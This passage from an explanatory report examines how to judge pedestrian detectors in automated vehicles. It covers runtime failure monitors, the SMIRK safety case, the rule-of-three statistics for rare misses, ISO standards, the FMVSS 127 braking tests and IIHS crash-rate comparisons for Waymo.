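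*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on aircraft landing, proposes reporting three figures: the share of dangerous images the monitor catches, the share it lets through, and the share of safe situations it wrongly rejects. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, give enough detail to calculate all three. Their monitor watches a lidar detector over four frames and looks for misses in a corridor 11 m wide and 50 m long ahead of the car. About 15 percent of the test frames contained one. Per 1,000 frames, its results work out as follows:

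| Share of frames with a miss that it catches | Correct alarms | Misses let through | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76 | 76 | 203 |
| 80% | 122 | 31 | 425 |
| 95% | 145 | 8 | 643 |

At the strictest setting, the vehicle would slow down in nearly four fifths of all frames, which is close to driving slowly all the time. Yatbaz and colleagues say that the setting should depend on how harmful misses are relative to false alarms. Moving from 80 to 95 percent catches 23 more frames with a miss but adds 218 false alarms. That is worthwhile if catching one such frame matters more than avoiding about ten needless slowdowns.

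Confidence-based monitors did worse than guessing in this test, with AUROCs of 0.44 and 0.42. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, so their highest confidence score is also higher. On a busy street, a detector can produce several very confident detections and still miss a child.

Looking for unfamiliar images doesn't solve this either, because detectors often miss people in ordinary photographs. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested monitors on a YOLO detector and everyday photographs of people. Three monitors that look for unusual features had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54. Their own monitor, which compares the detector's features with those of a foundation model, reached 0.93 after training on images with and without missed people.

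Zimmermann and colleagues then discarded the images their monitor rejected and measured recall on the rest. With the threshold set to reject 5 percent of safe images, recall rose from 64.3 to 84.5 percent. In bad weather, when a vehicle would most need the monitor, it rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 percent. They don't report what share of all images the monitor rejected. Rejecting an image also doesn't detect the people in it, and the vehicle still has to drive through that scene.

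Scores for single frames don't fully test a monitor, because a vehicle can tolerate isolated misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* gives an example in which the tracker loses a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more lead to a crash. A monitor that raises an alarm on the third miss in such a run is far more useful than one that raises it on the thirteenth, even if both catch the same number of misses.

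An early alarm matters because slowing down takes time. A vehicle needs 21 m to stop from 50 km/h and 9 m from 30 km/h, but braking gently from 50 to 30 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes 2.8 seconds. Yatbaz and colleagues also trained their monitor to predict misses in advance, and its AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.69 for the current frame to 0.67 for 2.5 seconds ahead. This suggests that the monitor mostly recognises difficult scenes, which change slowly. Recognising a difficult scene is enough to justify slowing down, but it doesn't show where the missed person is.

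A fixed rule may be enough for some conditions. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an undated article from a German research institute, recommends combining run-time monitoring with limits on where a detector operates. Its examples include people 3 to 50 m away with less than half of the body hidden. A vehicle can't control how much of a child a parked car hides, but it can measure rain and darkness. AP for people in rain at night was only 17 percent, even after special training, so a vehicle that relied on such a camera detector should slow down whenever it is both dark and raining, whether or not its monitor raises an alarm.

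## How few misses are few enough

Better training, extra sensors and monitors make dangerous misses rarer, but no detector finds every pedestrian. Before a vehicle goes on the road, its developers have to argue that the remaining misses are few enough. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feifel's doctoral thesis (2025) also treats safe pedestrian detection as something developers must argue for with evidence that others can verify.

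### From a rule for the car to a rule for the detector

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, began with a rule for a whole car on British roads in daylight: it must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derived three requirements for the detector:

1. It must find people on or close to the crossing from 50 m away, because they put the distance for a comfortable stop from 60 km/h on a damp road at about 50 m.
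2. It must not miss a person in more than one frame in five, because the next program in the chain ignores changes that last a single frame.
3. It must place each person within 50 cm of their true position.

The 50 m limit is cautious. At the assumed braking rate of 20 km/h per second, a car needs only 25 m to stop from 60 km/h, which leaves 1.5 seconds to detect the person and respond. The position limit is very strict if it applies to distance. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, an adult 50 m away is 35 pixels tall, and an error of a third of a pixel in the box's height shifts the estimated distance by 50 cm. The example car has a stereo camera, which can instead measure distance by comparing two views.

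Gauerhof and colleagues' detector used a region proposal network, like the first stage of Faster R-CNN. On JAAD, a public collection of driving video, its log-average miss rate was 29.0 percent for people more than 50 pixels tall and 46.8 percent for people 50 to 75 pixels tall. People at the required distance may appear even smaller. They couldn't test the one-in-five rule because they had no software for evaluating the detector over sequences of frames.

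The data also failed several of the written requirements, which a miss rate alone would not have shown. The videos came from North America and eastern Europe, most pedestrians were much closer than 50 m, and none of the footage showed fog or a person with a visible disability. Gauerhof and colleagues concluded that a public dataset like this one wasn't sufficient.

### A complete safety case in a simulator

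*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) adapted these requirements for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a YOLO detector checks the camera image for a person. SMIRK is permitted to operate only on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. At that speed, a car covers 78 m in four seconds, which is within the 80 m limit in most of the requirements.

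Borg and colleagues treated both kinds of error as potentially fatal. If the system misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but a driver can do almost nothing about needless braking. They therefore added a "safety cage", a program that rejects detections unlike the training images. These are the results on images kept aside for the final check:

| Requirement | Detector alone | With safety cage |
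|---|---|---|
| At least 93% correct within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false alarms per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| At most one miss in 99% of five-frame runs within 80 m | 99.87% | 97.7% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false alarms. With the cage, it stayed within that limit but failed the last requirement. Borg and colleagues counted that requirement as met because their test allowed 3 percent of runs to fail, although the written requirement allows only 1 percent.

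The cage, a safeguard against needless braking, removed 307 false alarms within 80 m, but it also removed 2,762 correct detections, or nine for every false alarm. Of these, 2,546 were of a road worker, the only man in these test images. The training images contained no road workers, so his clothing probably made him look unfamiliar. Such a safeguard can therefore increase the misses for one group of people.

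The 93 percent limit came from an example in AMLAS, a University of York framework for safety cases of this kind. Borg and colleagues checked that it suited SMIRK, but they didn't derive it from an acceptable number of injuries. Meeting the requirements didn't prevent every collision. SMIRK recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25 simulated encounters, yet the car hit two pedestrians because they started only 15 and 20 m away.

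### Three million encounters without a miss

A limit based on harm would be far lower than 7 percent. Suppose a developer accepts one serious collision caused by a missed detection per 100 million km, and the vehicle has to brake for someone every 100 km. If every failure to detect a person in time causes a serious collision, the detector can fail in at most one in a million of these encounters.

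Testing this takes an enormous number of encounters. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no miss in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Because e^(−3) is about 0.05:

upper bound on the miss rate ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show a miss rate below one in a million, the vehicle needs three million encounters without a miss, and more if any misses occur:

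| Misses during the test | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |

A test fleet with 2,000 such encounters a day would need more than four years to reach three million. The detector would also need a miss rate far below the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a true miss rate of one in a million, it would have only a 5 percent chance of completing the test without a miss, compared with 74 percent at a rate of one in ten million.

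If a camera and a lidar each had to miss fewer than one person in 1,000, each would need only 3,000 encounters without a miss to show it. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person less than once in a million encounters. But confirming independence requires the large joint test that testing the sensors separately was meant to avoid.

### What counts as a new encounter

Video produces many frames, but neighbouring frames mostly repeat the same test. SMIRK's final check used 202,712 images with a pedestrian, taken from 1,848 simulated scenarios, or about 110 images per scenario. On its own, the detector missed the pedestrian in 210 images within 80 m. If those misses had been independent, about three runs of five consecutive frames would have contained two or more of them, but 201 runs did.

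The upper bound depends on what counts as an encounter. If the detector had missed nobody, counting every image would have given an upper bound of 0.0015 percent. Counting every scenario would have given 0.16 percent, about 110 times higher. Even that is optimistic for real streets, because all 1,848 scenarios used the same three human figures.

Developers have to start counting again for each new condition, because encounters on dry days can't show that the miss rate is low enough in rain at night. A developer could allow a higher miss rate in rare conditions. If rain at night makes up 1 percent of encounters, a miss rate of one in 10,000 in those conditions adds one in a million to the overall rate, and 30,000 encounters in those conditions are enough to check it. But pedestrians crossing the road on rainy nights would face 100 times the risk that the developer had set as the limit.

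Retraining also restarts the count, because the retrained detector can miss pedestrians that the old version detected. Developers can avoid much of the repeat driving by running old recordings through the new version, but this only tests it on the cameras and conditions in those recordings.

### What the ISO standards require

International standards describe how to argue that a system is safe enough, but they don't set an acceptable miss rate. ISO 26262, the established standard for electronic systems in cars, deals with malfunctions such as a failed chip, but a detector may miss a woman in a dark coat without malfunctioning.

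ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this second kind. Borg and colleagues, who worked from a draft, describe a repeating process. Developers identify hazards and the conditions that trigger them, and change the design if the risk is unreasonable. They test known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet them. For a pedestrian detector, rain at night is a known scenario, while a person trapped under the car was probably an unknown one until 2023.

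ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on safety requirements, data quality, testing and post-release monitoring for AI components in road vehicles. Borg and colleagues point out that under standards like ISO 21448, each organisation must still decide how to collect its evidence and argue that it is enough.

### Track tests of whole vehicles

Regulators avoid judging the detector by testing whether the car stops. The US rule on automatic emergency braking is eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the government's online code of regulations. The system must work for pedestrians at speeds from just above 10 km/h to just below 73 km/h, but the tests stop at 65 km/h. The car must not touch the dummy in any of them:

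| Dummy | Car's speed | Lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking across from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day, low beams, high beams |
| Adult running across from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 km/h | Day, low beams, high beams |
| Adult walking ahead in the lane | 10–65 km/h | Day, low beams, high beams |

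The dark tests allow at most 0.2 lux of ambient light, a hundredth of the street lighting in the IIHS test of reflective clothing. That makes them demanding, but they take place on dry roads without rain or fog, and none includes a child.

The child test leaves little time for a missed detection. The child walks at 5 km/h and clears the side of the parked cars about 1.6 seconds before reaching the middle of the approaching car's path. At 50 km/h, the approaching car covers 22 m in that time and needs 21 m to stop, given the reaction time and braking assumed earlier. The test surface has enough grip for harder braking, which would allow a few more missed frames.

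Only two tests check for needless braking. The car drives at 80 km/h in both, over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other. A system could pass both tests and still brake for shadows or litter bins. The number of runs is also a limitation. By the rule of three, 100 runs without contact would show only that the failure rate under those conditions is below 3 percent.

As of December 2026, the proposed delay from 2029 to 2031 is not final. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Perez quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety as calling the delay unnecessary. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, NHTSA estimated that the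 rule would save at least 360 lives a year, a figure that includes crashes between vehicles. On that estimate, about 720 more people would die over a two-year delay if manufacturers made no improvements before the new deadline.

The 11 cargo vans and heavy pickups in the latest IIHS tests (2026) also differed in how well they performed at night. Two were rated good at avoiding pedestrians, three acceptable, four marginal and two poor. The two rated poor have no automatic braking. The marginal systems didn't slow enough in most night trials with an adult dummy, and some vehicles did much worse with low beams than with high beams.

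Several vehicles had more trouble with a child by day than with an adult at night. In some runs, the system detected the child dummy at a distance and then lost it as the vehicle approached, a failure that a test on still images of distant children would not reveal. IIHS suggests that the tall front end may hide a short child from sensors mounted near the mirror. For example, if a camera is 1.9 m above the road and the front edge of the bonnet is 1.8 m ahead of it and 1.4 m high, the bonnet hides the lower half of a 1.1 m tall child 3 m in front of the vehicle.

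### Judging by crashes

Crash rates measure the performance of the whole vehicle, including its detector, tracker, braking and choice of speed, so nobody has to decide which misses are critical or how much each should count. They also reflect failures that a detector test leaves out, such as the lost object history in the Tempe crash.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from IIHS, is the most useful independent comparison. It found that driverless Waymo vehicles had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, which implies about 64 Waymo crashes. Allowing for chance, the true reduction would be roughly 60 to 76 percent, so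 chance does not explain the overall difference.

However, the result depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes to count. Robotaxi companies must report minor contacts that human drivers would never report to the police, so the researchers read each account and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Across all the automated vehicles in the study, only 22 percent of the crashes definitely or possibly qualified. If the same share applied to driverless Waymo vehicles, the researchers excluded about 230 crashes, and about 140 of those exclusions would have to be wrong to erase the difference. That seems unlikely, especially since human drivers also fail to report some reportable crashes. Teoh and colleagues say the method can't continue as fleets grow. Hughes (2026) also notes in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that robotaxi data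 are much harder to sort through than human crash data.

There is much less evidence about pedestrians. The 68 percent covers all crashes, and the detailed results that Teoh and colleagues highlight concern rear-end collisions between vehicles. Waymo's own latest figure, 95 percent fewer serious crashes, isn't specific to pedestrians either (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news item based on Electrek's reporting, mentions an earlier Waymo claim that its cars are 25 times safer for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo employees produced that figure, and a second-hand summary isn't a good enough reason to rely on it.

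Miles are also an imperfect measure of exposure, because a car encounters far more pedestrians in a mile past a busy school than in a mile through an industrial estate. The reduction varied by city, so an average over cities is weak evidence for what would happen in a new one. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. According to the Chinese item, the rate in Austin was slightly higher than for human drivers, over a small mileage.

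The same item reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph (40 km/h), compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Slower streets make crashes less severe whoever is driving. Waymo also had a larger share of its crashes in the dark than human drivers did, but this isn't evidence of poor night vision without data on how much of its driving was at night.

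Waymo's measured advantage also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars without automatic braking. If sober, attentive drivers in modern cars crashed half as often as the average, Waymo's advantage over them would be 37 percent instead of 68 percent.

Automated fleets have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they kill fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. US drivers kill roughly one pedestrian per 450 million miles, with higher rates in cities. At the average rate, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 64 percent chance of covering 200 million miles without killing a pedestrian. A fleet would have to drive about 1.35 billion miles without killing one to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower. Updating the software during those miles would raise the same problem as retraining a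 detector.

Crash counts are also available only after people have faced the risk, and they leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody, such as driving past a stopped school bus. They can hide differences between groups, since a fleet could have fewer crashes overall while hitting more children or wheelchair users. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, a US insurers' association, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses. For pedestrians, it would be useful to break crashes down by age, light, weather and impact speed, and to record when the vehicle first detected each person it hit.
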